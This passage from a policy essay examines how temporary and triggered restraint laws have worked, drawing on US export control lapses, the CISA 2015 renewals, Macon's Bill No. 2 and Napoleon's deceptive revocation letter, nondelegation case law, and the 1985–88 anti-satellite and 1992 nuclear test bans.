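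Oh's argument about surveillance powers, that renewal depends on which law would apply after a lapse, explains this well. Under the emergency orders, a lapse left the existing rules almost unchanged. Lawmakers on either side could therefore block a bill they disliked without putting the country at risk. If a lapse had let companies ship missile components to anyone, Congress would probably have found a compromise within weeks. Congress did act when the emergency powers fell short, on confidentiality in 2000 and 2014 and on penalties in 2007, but each time it fixed only that problem or adopted a measure that lasted only a few months.

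### The permanent law of 2018

By 2018, worry about China had given lawmakers a stronger shared purpose. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense bill, which also tightened screening of foreign investment. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the act would close gaps that could let artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors reach "potential adversaries such as Beijing".

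The act also avoided much of the old dispute between exporters and those who wanted tighter controls. It created a new process for identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed such controls. Exporters kept familiar rules because, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains, the act wrote longstanding policy into law and did not require changes to the existing regulations. The act also gave the department's agents their own police powers and raised the maximum civil penalty to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

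The new act has no general expiry date, and Congress had good reason to leave one out. After the old act expired in 1994, export controls rested on emergency powers for nearly 24 years, apart from two short revivals of the act, and Congress passed no new export control law in that time. A permanent statute removed the legal gaps and the need for yearly emergency notices.

But the 2018 act also dropped a useful form of review. Under the 1979 act, controls imposed for foreign policy reasons expired each year unless renewed, and the administration had to report to Congress on how they would serve their purpose. Lawmakers could have kept this smaller deadline, which would have let only some of the controls lapse, while making the rest of the law permanent.

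### A lapse the president could not fill

The executive had no ready substitute for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 when it expired on September 30, 2025. The act encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another by limiting their liability and shielding what they share from public records requests.

Sharing remained legal, but Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, carried a warning that the protections would not cover new exchanges. A president can direct agencies to keep accepting information, but an order can't simply replace a statutory protection against lawsuits. The evidence of how companies responded is mostly advice from their lawyers, which doesn't show how much sharing stopped. After the first revival, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients that sharing under the act "may now resume" but that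 they should prepare for another lapse.

Congress revived the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) on November 12, 2025, in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026. The act then lapsed for a few days. On February 3, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, and made the renewal retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Retroactive protection helps companies that took the risk of sharing information during the gap, but it can't recover warnings that more cautious companies never sent.

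Another stopgap moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. Major business groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The Trump administration also wanted a long renewal, and a House draft bill on AI would extend the act too. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the act, insisted on adding a provision about speech. On December 8, with three days left, House leaders introduced a spending bill with another short extension, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

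This fits poorly with a simple reading of Oh's argument, because companies lost something immediately and Congress still didn't agree on a lasting renewal. But the loss did lead to a series of quick revivals, whereas the export control act stayed expired for six years and then for seventeen.

### What the expiry dates told other countries

American export controls continued each time the statute lapsed, and the executive decided when to change them during the lapses. Foreign buyers could therefore learn far more from the department's regulations than from the act's expiry date. In 1995 sellers needed a license to send a computer to countries such as Russia and China if it could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. By January 2002 the government had raised that limit to 190,000 million. Applications to export computer hardware fell from more than 11,000 in 1993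 to 14 in 2003. The government also tightened some controls, and in 1997 it began publishing a list of foreign organizations suspected of diverting goods to weapons programs.

The lapses may still have done some diplomatic damage. The Congressional Research Service's 2010 report records the argument that the United States undermined its credibility by urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export control laws while its own had expired. The argument is plausible, but the report gives no example of a country that did less to strengthen its laws for that reason.

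A rival would also need to know what the executive could do after a restraint statute expired. A president could continue a ban on air force test flights by not ordering any. Stopping private companies would be harder, because the emergency law covers dealings in which foreigners have an interest and would not obviously reach an American firm developing a technology at home with its own money and staff.

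Even where a president could continue the restraint, a rival could rely on it less than on a statute in force. The export controls lasted because five presidents from both parties wanted them, and any of them could have ended the emergency without a vote in Congress.

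## Macon's Bill No. 2: a trade ban triggered by foreign conduct in 1810

In May 1810 Congress tried making a trade ban depend on what foreign governments did. Macon's Bill No. 2 left American trade open with both Britain and France, which were at war with each other. If one of them stopped interfering with American shipping and the other refused to follow, a ban would revive against the one that refused. Napoleon triggered this provision with a letter. The bill was an early example of a trade ban triggered by the conduct of rival powers, whereas American export controls for most of the years after 1990 depended on presidential decisions.

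### Earlier bans and an earlier trigger

Britain and France each wanted to stop neutral ships from supplying the other. Napoleon's Milan Decree of 1807, which reinforced his Berlin Decree of 1806, let the French seize any neutral ship that had submitted to a British search. Britain's Orders in Council of 1807 let the Royal Navy seize ships trading with France. An American captain bound for Bordeaux could therefore lose his ship to the British if he refused a search, or to the French if he allowed one.

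Congress responded in 1806 by banning certain British goods, and in December 1807 it imposed an embargo that kept American ships from sailing to foreign ports. The government's net customs revenue fell from $16.5 million in 1807 to about $7 million in the following years, and neither Britain nor France gave way. In March 1809 Congress replaced the embargo with the Non-Intercourse Act, which banned trade only with those two countries.

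The Non-Intercourse Act had both an expiry date and a trigger. The President could reopen trade with Britain or France by proclaiming that the country had revoked its edicts. In April 1809 the British minister in Washington, David Erskine, promised that the Orders in Council would end on June 10, and President James Madison at once proclaimed that trade with Britain could resume after that date. The British government then disavowed Erskine's promise, and in August Madison had to reverse his proclamation with a second one, *Renewal of Trade*.

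The Non-Intercourse Act lapsed on May 1, 1810, at the end of a session of Congress. Congress passed its replacement the same day. The new law was named after Representative Nathaniel Macon, although he had neither written nor approved of it.

### How the act worked

The lapse had already reopened trade with both countries. *An Act concerning the commercial intercourse* (1810), as the formal title of Macon's Bill begins, closed American harbors to both countries' warships. Its fourth section set out the trigger, which applied if either power changed its edicts before March 3, 1811, so that they would "cease to violate the neutral commerce of the United States". The President was to declare the change by proclamation, and the other power then had three months to change its edicts too. If it didn't, nine sections of the lapsed Non-Intercourse Act would revive against it, including the ban on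 its goods.

| What the two powers do | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither revokes its edicts | Trade stays open with both |
| France revokes and Britain does not follow | The ban revives against Britain |
| Britain revokes and France does not follow | The ban revives against France |
| One revokes and the other follows within three months | Trade stays open with both |

The wording treated Britain and France alike, but their incentives differed. Britain controlled the sea, and more than half of American foreign trade in 1810 was with Britain and its dependencies. Britain would keep that trade if neither power acted, so it had little reason to revoke its Orders. France gained much less from open trade, but by revoking its decrees it could trigger an American ban on trade with Britain.

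### Napoleon's letter

John Armstrong, the American minister in Paris, had received no official copy of the act. In July he gave the French foreign minister, the Duc de Cadore, a copy printed in a newspaper. Napoleon chose to have Cadore write a letter instead of issuing a decree of repeal. On August 2 he sent Cadore a draft, advising that the simplest version would be the best, as the *Correspondance de Napoléon Premier* records.

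Cadore wrote to Armstrong on August 5 that the Berlin and Milan decrees "are revoked" and would cease to have effect after November 1. His condition was that either Britain revoke its Orders and give up its rules on blockades, or the United States "cause their rights to be respected by the English". Congress had asked for a revocation first and offered action against the other power three months later, but Cadore made the revocation depend on the American action and left Napoleon to judge whether it was enough.

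Napoleon had explained shortly before how he could make such a concession and still keep American goods out. French privateers would let American sugar and coffee through, and French customs officers could then turn the cargo away as English merchandise. "Thus it is evident that we should commit ourselves to nothing," he concluded. On the day of Cadore's letter, he also signed a secret decree confiscating American ships that the letter described as merely held.

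### A proclamation without evidence

Madison had set his own condition. In June and July he sent word to Armstrong that he would not act on a French revocation unless France returned the American property it had recently seized, or at least agreed to discuss returning it. His instructions called this "an indispensable evidence of the just purpose of France".

Madison went ahead without that evidence. In *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France*, dated November 2, 1810, he declared that the French edicts had ceased to violate American commerce the day before. Cadore's letter had taken seven weeks to reach Washington, so nobody there could have known what French officials did on November 1. Madison's government did not have the letter directly from Armstrong and relied on what Armstrong had sent to the American minister in London. Madison presumed that France would return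 the property, and in December he told Congress that it had not.

The British foreign secretary, Lord Wellesley, had already replied that Britain would drop its restrictions once the French repeal had taken effect. Britain did not accept the letter as proof that it had, and the American ban on British goods revived on February 2, 1811. The French continued to seize American ships, and Napoleon required those not seized to carry French licenses. On March 2 Congress passed another act that imposed the ban on Britain directly, so the ban no longer depended on Madison's finding alone. The act also committed Congress to the claim that France had complied.

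A formal French decree of repeal surfaced more than a year later. *Papers Relating to America*, a British collection of diplomatic documents, includes the letter with which the American envoy in London presented it in May 1812. The decree was dated April 28, 1811, applied the repeal from November 1, 1810, and cited the American act of March 2, 1811, as a reason. Even if the date was genuine, Napoleon formally repealed his decrees only after the United States had acted against Britain, although Congress had required the repeal to come first.

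### What historians dispute

Madison had little trust in Napoleon, although Infoplease's *War of 1812* says that Napoleon "tricked" him into restoring the ban on Britain. In May 1810 Madison had written to Thomas Jefferson that Napoleon's latest confiscations "comprise robbery, theft, and breach of trust". In October, two weeks before the proclamation, he told Jefferson that he hoped to gain at least "the advantage" of "having but one contest on our hands at a time".

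Joel Barlow, a poet and diplomat who supported Madison, published a defense of the decision, using reasons Madison had supplied. Barlow argued that Congress had been concerned with edicts against neutral shipping at sea, which were separate from French seizures of property on French territory. He also argued that fairness required Madison to treat Cadore's promise as he had treated Erskine's, by acting on it before France had carried it out. The first argument is hard to reconcile with Madison's instructions to Armstrong. The second leaves out that Erskine's promise was unconditional and that acting on it early had already embarrassed the government. Robert Smith, the secretary of state who had countersigned the proclamation, publicly attacked the decision within a year.

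In the spring of 1811 Madison was still complaining to Jefferson that it was "difficult to understand the meaning of Bonaparte towards us" (quoted in Sloan 1997, a review of *The Papers of James Madison, Presidential Series, Volume 3*). He may therefore have been unsure what France would do. On the whole, the letters suggest that Madison accepted the promise as a gamble, knowing it was doubtful, because it let him put pressure on Britain.

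Historians also disagree about why the United States declared war on Britain in June 1812. J. C. A. Stagg, the editor of Madison's papers, told Cambridge University Press in an interview that war or peace depended on the Orders in Council. Madison's government chose war when it concluded that Britain would not repeal them while the war against Napoleon lasted. In his view, other grievances, such as the British navy forcing American sailors into service, would not have caused a war that year by themselves. The naval historian Andrew Lambert argues instead that Madison's party wanted Canadian land and used the trade dispute as an excuse. Trautsch (2013), reviewing Lambert's book, finds this unconvincing because earlier historians looked for territorial motives and found little evidence of them.

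If Stagg is right, Macon's Bill mattered a good deal, because it left the United States formally satisfied with France and in open conflict with Britain over the Orders. Two members of Madison's cabinet, Smith and Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin, told the French minister around the time of the proclamation that they expected war to follow. About ten years later, Gallatin came across Napoleon's secret decree and wrote that if the United States had known of the decree, it would not have taken the position that "ultimately led to the war." The British government later complained in The Gazette, its official journal, that the American trade measures had been "evidently unequal" in their operation. But Britain had adopted the Orders long before the act, and the two countries might have fought over them anyway. Britain withdrew the Orders on June 23, 1812, five days after the United States declared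 war and before the news could cross the Atlantic.

### How a rival can satisfy a trigger with words

The act called for both a change in the edicts and an end to their effects, but Madison accepted an announcement that the edicts had changed as proof that their effects had ended. A government can revoke an edict in an afternoon, but establishing whether it has stopped seizing ships takes months, and merchants and consuls are most likely to know.

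Congress gave the power that had not revoked its edicts three months to do so, but set aside no time to check the claim of the power that said it had. It could have required, for example, three months without a seizure before any proclamation. It also made no provision for a revocation that turned out to be false. Madison had withdrawn his 1809 proclamation when Britain disavowed Erskine, but Napoleon never disavowed Cadore, so no single event forced Madison to reconsider. Congress asked only Madison to judge the facts, and he had spent years trying to get one of the two powers to yield.

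Most triggers in a restraint statute would tempt a rival to hide what it had done, the opposite of Napoleon's deception. If a ban on aircraft that choose their own targets ended when another country flew one, a rival that benefited from the ban would conceal its flights. If a law instead started a ban once a rival announced its own halt, the rival could make a false announcement, as Napoleon did. In both cases, the official who judges the facts may also be biased. A president who wants to resume testing has a reason to accept thin evidence of a foreign test, and one who wants to keep the ban has a reason to overlook good evidence. The same temptations existed in the 1980s, when Congress tied limits on American anti-satellite tests to a presidential certification about Soviet ones.

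### What Congress may leave to the President

The revived ban soon led to a legal challenge over whether Congress could write a law this way. The brig *Aurora* left Liverpool on December 16, 1810, three days after news of Madison's proclamation arrived there, and reached New Orleans in February 1811, after the ban had revived. Officials seized the cargo. Its claimant, Robert Burnside, took the case to the Supreme Court, which decided it in *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813).

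Burnside's lawyer, Joseph Ingersoll, argued that Congress had handed its power to the President. He said that making a law's revival depend on a proclamation gave the proclamation "the force of a law". He also objected that importers had no fair warning, since until February 2 nobody could know whether Britain would revoke its Orders and prevent the ban. The government's lawyer answered that Congress had made the law itself and had only prescribed what evidence would prove a fact.

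The Court sided with the government. Justice William Johnson wrote that he saw "no sufficient reason" why Congress could not revive an act "either expressly or conditionally". The old act's expiry date did not prevent its revival. The opinion did not examine whether France had revoked its decrees. An importer could thus lose a cargo because of a presidential finding that was probably wrong.

Later cases allowed the President more judgment. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a tariff law that let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter free of duty. The law told the President to suspend this exemption for countries whose own duties he considered "unequal and unreasonable". The Court relied on the *Aurora* case and described the President as an agent who identified the event that would put Congress's decision into effect. Whether a duty is unreasonable is much more a matter of opinion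 than whether an edict is still in force, and two justices thought Congress had gone too far.

In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Court upheld a law that let the President raise or lower tariffs to offset differences between American and foreign production costs. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress may delegate such decisions if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts still apply that standard, and a trigger based on a foreign weapons test should easily meet it.

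Congress has less freedom to overrule a finding it dislikes. For decades it gave powers to the executive while keeping a "legislative veto", which let one or both chambers cancel a decision without passing a new law. The Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had suspended his deportation under a power Congress had given them. The House alone then voted to cancel the suspension. The Court held that a vote with such legal effects is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White, dissenting, wrote that the ruling cast doubt on similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes. He thought it would force Congress either to withhold powers the executive needed or to grant them without a check.

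After *Chadha*, Congress cannot write a law under which a president's certification ends the aircraft ban "unless the Senate disapproves". It can require the president to send it the evidence and wait, for example, 60 days before the certification takes effect, which gives members time to pass a law blocking it. But the president would probably veto that law, so Congress would need enough votes to override him. Congress could instead provide that a certification has no effect until a new law approves it. That would guard against a hasty finding, but it would let 41 senators keep the ban in place after a rival had plainly broken its side of the bargain. Congress also cannot assign the finding to an official it can remove, as the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a dispute over budget cuts.

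Critics of delegation hoped the Supreme Court would limit it further in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned fees that telecommunications companies pay to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress had set no maximum rate. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because Congress had "sufficiently guided and constrained" the agency's discretion, in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

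The opinions still give drafters reason to be careful. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, both Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, would require tighter limits as the delegated power grows. Howe and Shemtob (2025) report in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* that Gorsuch also wants courts to look beyond the intelligible principle test. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Court's precedents leave it free to strike down a delegation in a future case.

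A trigger tied to foreign weapons tests would be fairly safe from court challenge even under a stricter rule on delegation. Kavanaugh would give Congress more room to delegate in national security and foreign policy, where the President already has constitutional powers. A law that let an agency end a restraint on private companies whenever it judged the technology "safe enough" would be easier to challenge, because it would combine great power over domestic industry with a vague standard.

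## The anti-satellite test ban of 1985–1988

In December 1985 Congress barred the Air Force from testing a new missile against satellites unless the President certified that the Soviet Union had tested an anti-satellite weapon. Congress had first set an easier condition, allowing tests once the President certified that the United States was negotiating in good faith. President Ronald Reagan, who wanted the weapon, met that condition in August 1985. He opposed the ban that followed, but he never certified a Soviet test in the nearly three years before it expired.

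### Two ways to destroy a satellite

The Soviet weapon had to enter its target's orbit, so launch crews had to wait for that orbit to pass over their site, which took six hours on average, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A History of Anti-Satellite Programs* (2012). A rocket then launched the 1,400-kilogram interceptor, and ground controllers guided it toward the satellite over one or two trips around the Earth. The interceptor used its own radar to get within tens of meters, then exploded and hit the satellite with shrapnel.

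The American weapon could strike much sooner. An F-15 fighter fired a two-stage missile from high altitude, and a homing device tracked the satellite by its heat and rammed it. Because the aircraft could fly to a suitable launch point, the Air Force had more choice about which satellites to attack and when.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) that the Soviet interceptor could threaten satellites in low orbits, but not the critical early-warning and communications satellites much higher up. It also judged that the United States depended more on military satellites than the Soviet Union did, since Soviet forces were mostly close to home and could use landlines.

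The Soviet Union last tested its interceptor in June 1982. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, announced a moratorium that would last as long as other countries refrained from "stationing in outer space anti-satellite systems of any type". The moratorium therefore also had a trigger tied to rivals' conduct, although the Soviet government could end it without changing any law. The wording left unclear whether an American test would end the moratorium, because the American missile was fired from an aircraft and not stationed in space.

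### A condition the President could meet alone

Congress first put conditions on American tests in 1983. Under the version in *Public Law 98-525* (1984), the President had to certify four things before the Air Force could fire at an object in space:

- The United States was trying in good faith to negotiate the strictest limits on anti-satellite weapons that were consistent with its national security.
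- Testing was necessary in the meantime to avert "clear and irrevocable harm" to national security.
- Testing would not be an irreversible step that gravely damaged the prospects for negotiation.
- Testing was consistent with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

Tests could begin 15 days after Congress received the certification. Another act that month allowed no tests before March 1, 1985, and no more than three in that fiscal year. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Turns to Air Defenses* reported a fear that a rapid series of tests would let the administration deploy the weapon quickly, which would challenge the Soviets to match it.

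Reagan sent his certification on August 20, 1985. The accompanying statement (Reagan Library, 1985) said the administration was negotiating in good faith but argued that a comprehensive ban was "not verifiable or in our national security interest". It added that the administration had not yet found any new limit that met Congress's requirements.

These positions were compatible, because Congress had asked only for limits consistent with national security and had let the President decide which ones qualified. American and Soviet negotiators were also discussing space weapons in Geneva at the time. But a president who disliked every limit could have met the condition just as easily.

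Moscow warned that it would feel free to deploy an anti-satellite weapon in space if the American test went ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Test Set Despite Soviet Threat*. On September 13 an Air Force missile destroyed an aging research satellite called Solwind, 555 kilometers up, the only time the American missile hit a satellite. The Pentagon had chosen Solwind because the purpose-built target had technical problems. The collision left more than 250 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the last of them stayed in orbit until 2002.

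### The switch to a Soviet trigger

The House and Senate had disagreed about these tests earlier that year. In May the Senate voted 74 to 9 for a proposal by John Warner, a Virginia Republican, to allow three tests if Reagan told Congress that they would not wreck negotiations. It voted 51 to 35 against a ban proposed by John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 26 the House voted 229 to 193 for an amendment by George Brown, a California Democrat, that banned tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own.

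The Senate's approach prevailed at first. On November 8 Congress enacted *Public Law 99-145* (1985), which kept the good-faith certification and allowed up to three tests before October 1986. Six weeks later Congress adopted the House's approach in a large spending act, *Public Law 99-190* (1985). The Air Force had put two target satellites into orbit the day before.

Section 8097 of the new act barred the government from spending money under any act to test the American weapon "against an object in space". The ban would hold until the President certified that the Soviets had tested a "dedicated anti-satellite weapon" against an object in space since October 3, 1985, so earlier Soviet tests did not count.

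Congress combined this trigger with expiry dates. The table draws on the acts and on a note in the United States Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010).

| Date of law | What the President had to certify before a test | Limits and end dates |
|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | Good-faith negotiation and three other points | No tests before March 1, 1985; at most three in fiscal year 1985 |
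| November 8, 1985 | The same four points | At most three tests before October 1, 1986 |
| December 19, 1985 | A Soviet test after October 3, 1985 | Ban through September 30, 1986 |
| November 14, 1986 | A Soviet test after November 14, 1986 | Ban until October 1, 1987 |
| December 4, 1987 | A Soviet test after December 4, 1987 | Ban until October 1, 1988, for the F-15 missile only |

Supporters therefore had to get the ban passed again each year. They attached it to defense and spending bills that the administration needed, which probably explains how the ban became law over Reagan's objections.

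Only the President could certify a Soviet test, and Reagan wanted to resume American tests. Madison was in a similar position in 1810, when he accepted Napoleon's letter as proof because it suited his policy. But a promise to stop seizing ships was much easier to fake than an interception in orbit. Western analysts had counted the earlier Soviet interceptions and judged which succeeded, so they could have challenged a false claim. By contrast, outsiders could hardly disprove Reagan's August 1985 certification of his own government's good faith.

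### Aiming at a star

The Air Force soon looked for tests it could still carry out. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported* described a plan for two or three more tests by the end of September 1986. The missile's sensor would lock onto the heat of a star instead of a satellite, so the missile would have no object in space to hit. Engineers could still learn whether the heat of flying through the atmosphere disturbed the sensor.

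The Air Force continued testing the missile without engaging a target in space. The wording of the ban allowed this, since Congress had forbidden only tests against objects in space, not development, flights or firings without a target. The White House's report to Congress, *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), mentions "several tests against a point in space" alongside the single interception.

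These tests were only partly a loophole. The Federation of American Scientists, which favored a mutual moratorium on tests against objects in space, reasoned that a moratorium would hold back the homing sensors, the most critical and least developed part of such weapons. A star stays in a fixed direction, whereas a satellite crosses the sky at several kilometers per second, so a sensor that finds a star may still miss a satellite. Peace Magazine (1986), which welcomed the ban, doubted that star tests would give the Air Force confidence in the weapon. The White House agreed that it needed more tests against real objects to be sure the weapon worked.

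The wording therefore blocked the most important step, and outsiders could see whether the Air Force had taken it. The drawback was that the program's engineers kept working and learning, so the United States could have resumed full tests fairly quickly after a certification. A rival would have seen this ability as a threat, but it also made the trigger credible, because a country that has disbanded its program cannot respond soon when another country tests.

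The Soviet Union could have used the same gap by flying its interceptor at an empty point in space, which would have given Reagan nothing to certify. The word "dedicated" also left out weapons built for other purposes, such as the nuclear-armed missile interceptors around Moscow, which could destroy satellites in low orbits. In 1987 a Soviet rocket carried what was reportedly an unarmed test platform for a space "battle station", meant to counter American missile defenses in space, but the platform failed to reach orbit. Even a successful launch would not have met the American condition unless the platform had been tested against an object.

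A broader definition would have caught more of this activity but made the trigger harder to apply. The White House argued against a treaty partly because many space systems could damage a satellite without being designed as weapons, and were difficult to distinguish from weapons. The same difficulty is a reason for a statute to use a narrow event that both sides can recognize as its trigger.

### Was it a unilateral concession?

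The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Backs Final Tests of Anti-Satellite Weapon* reported that Warner called a ban "a unilateral concession which would erode the U.S. position" at the Geneva talks. The Soviet Union had a working weapon and the United States did not, so he thought a halt would concede Soviet supremacy. Representative Ken Kramer, a Colorado Republican, made the same point by comparing the talks to a game of marbles, which nobody can win after giving all their marbles away.

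Supporters replied that the Soviets were holding back too. Representative Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, called the situation "tacit arms control" and described the Soviet weapon as "out of the Stone Age", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House*. Kerry argued that testing the more advanced American weapon would let "a far more dangerous genie out of the bottle". Brown later said that new Soviet tests would help Moscow improve its crude system.

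The trigger dealt with part of Warner's objection, since a Soviet test would have freed the United States to resume testing, but not with the complaint that the two countries were stopping at different stages. The White House argued in 1987 that Moscow could safely observe its moratorium because it already had a proven weapon and could use it, or start testing again, at any time. The White House also wanted to be able to destroy Soviet satellites that tracked American ships, and a mutual halt would have left them safe.

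Supporters of the ban had the better case on balance, though it was not clear-cut. The Soviet interceptor was slow and could not reach the most important American satellites, and the Office of Technology Assessment rated the Soviet ship-tracking satellites as only a limited threat at the time. The United States also had more to lose if both countries built better anti-satellite weapons. This judgment depends on what each side's weapons and satellites could do in 1985. The halt would have been much riskier if the Soviet interceptor had been able to reach high orbits.

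### Whether the ban worked

The ban changed what the Air Force did. The Air Force had planned at least two tests against targets in orbit in 1986, and the Pentagon later wanted three more in 1988, but none of them took place.

The ban's effect on the Soviet Union is much less certain. The Soviet Union had stopped testing more than three years before the ban, and it kept to its moratorium after the American interception of September 1985, when Congress still allowed tests. Soviet leaders may have been more concerned with discouraging Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense program, which he had announced a few months before Andropov's moratorium. The ban removed the risk that a series of American tests in 1986 would lead them to resume testing, but nobody can know whether they would have done so without it.

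The American missile had other troubles. Its estimated cost had risen from $1.5 billion in 1982 to $4.1 billion in 1985. In May 1987 the House voted 229 to 188, largely along party lines, to continue the ban for another year. By the following spring the administration had given up on testing the missile. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reports that Representative Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, blamed the cancellation on both opposition in Congress and numerous development problems. Because engineers could no longer test the complete weapon, the ban probably made the development problems harder to fix and so contributed to the program's end, but a cheaper and more reliable missile might have outlasted the ban.

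On April 28, 1988, Brown asked the House to make the ban permanent and lost 205 to 197. He got 32 fewer votes than supporters had the year before. Some members may have accepted a yearly ban but not a permanent one, which would fit Adler and Walker's point that legislators pass temporary laws more readily. Others may have seen little purpose in banning tests that nobody planned to conduct. The House also voted 212 to 195 against giving the Air Force $100 million for a ground-based anti-satellite weapon.

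The last ban expired on October 1, 1988. It had covered only the abandoned F-15 missile, so it would not have restricted the newer weapons the Air Force was developing. Congress used a similar exception for foreign tests when it restricted nuclear testing in 1992.

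## The nuclear test ban of 1992

In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that limited American nuclear tests for four years and banned them after September 30, 1996, unless a foreign state tested. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the ban under the law's wording, but the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The anti-satellite ban had a similar trigger, but the Soviet Union never set it off, so the nuclear law is better evidence of what a government does after a foreign test releases it from a restraint.

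### Fifteen more tests, then none

The law is known as the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, after Senators Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican; James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat; and George Mitchell of Maine, the Democratic majority leader. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) contains the text they offered on August 3, 1992, and much of the debate.

Their plan halted testing until July 1, 1993. After that, the President could hold up to five tests a year and 15 in all, mainly to check new safety features on existing warheads. These were explosives that resist accidental detonation, plutonium cores that withstand fire, and wiring that keeps stray electricity from setting off the weapon.

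By March 1 of each year the President had to send Congress a report listing the planned tests and the warheads the country would keep. The report also had to include a plan for a multilateral test ban by September 30, 1996. Testing could begin 90 days after the report was submitted unless Congress passed a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President could veto.

The United States could use one test a year to check whether a weapon still worked, if the President certified that the test was vital and Congress did not disapprove within 60 days. Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada, could also conduct one test a year. Both tests counted toward the annual limit of five. William Cohen, a Maine Republican, calculated that this could leave only nine tests in total for safety.

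Senators disagreed about whether that was enough. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, submitted an estimate that fitting every safety feature to seven types of warhead would take at least 40 tests. Mitchell cited the weapons physicist Ray Kidder, who had testified that four tests would be enough to put safer explosives in the two submarine warheads. The danger was real, since in 1980 a bomber carrying nuclear missiles had burned for hours on a North Dakota runway, and only the wind direction had kept the fire away from them. But the armed services had not ordered any of the safety changes, which weakened the argument that the tests were urgent.

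Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, warned that mistakes could go unnoticed under a ban. During an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, engineers had changed the explosive in a missile warhead called the W52. They trusted their calculations so much that they did not test the warhead until two years after the moratorium ended, when it failed. Computers had improved greatly by 1992, but Reid said that recent tests had still surprised weapon designers.

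### Where the exception came from

When its sponsors introduced the amendment, it prohibited underground tests after September 30, 1996, with no exception if another country conducted a test. The table compares this version with the others from that summer.

| Version | What it restricted | Whose test would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| House defense bill, June 4 | All tests for one year | Any former Soviet republic's, if the President certified it |
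| House energy and water bill | All tests for one year | The former Soviet Union's |
| Senate committee's bill | All tests for one year, except safety tests the President certified | Nobody's |
| Senate amendment as introduced, August 3 | All tests after September 30, 1996 | Nobody's |
| Exon's description of it the same day | The same | Russia's |
| Law signed in October | The same | Any foreign state's |

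Exon told the Senate that the cutoff would apply "provided Russia does not test beyond this date as well", although the text he was defending had no such condition. Cohen, going by the text, objected that ending tests on a fixed date, whatever other countries did, would give up American leverage over them. Hatfield said he had "no problems" with a change to satisfy "the Senator from Maine" about the 1996 date. He probably meant Cohen, though Mitchell also represented Maine.

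The Senate adopted the amendment that day by 68 to 26. By then it seems to have included an exception for foreign tests, though accounts differ on which countries it covered. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported that a test by Russia "or any other country" would lift the ban. *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a voting guide from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, mentions only the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics. The newspaper's version is more likely, because the House later accepted the Senate's provision and the final law covers any foreign state.

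Thomas Graham, who became acting head of the government's arms control agency in January 1993, explains the change as a concession to the White House. Earlier drafts named only Russia, he writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*. Bush's officials opposed the amendment and hoped that China would free the United States from the ban by testing after the 15 American tests were over.

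Graham's memoir gets some dates wrong, including the start of the Soviet moratorium, so it is weak evidence for exactly when the wording changed. The motive is believable, because China had recently tested a bomb of about one megaton and had not joined any moratorium. Most likely the sponsors added the exception during the August 3 debate, partly to answer Cohen, and made it broad to soften White House opposition.

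### Restraint that depended on other countries

Foreign moratoriums on testing also affected the timing of the law. In October 1991 the Soviet Union announced a one-year halt to testing, which Russia continued, and in April 1992 France suspended its tests. Russia and France wanted the United States to join them. Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, said his country would be "forced to resume testing next year" if the Americans did not stop. Reid reported that President Boris Yeltsin had already ordered preparations for two to four explosions a year at Russia's Arctic test site.

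Hatfield pointed out that the nine-month American halt would still be running when the Russian one was due to expire. Mitchell argued that the American halt would help Yeltsin resist generals who wanted to test again. The sponsors also had in mind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it, and many regarded an end to testing as the nuclear powers' side of the bargain.

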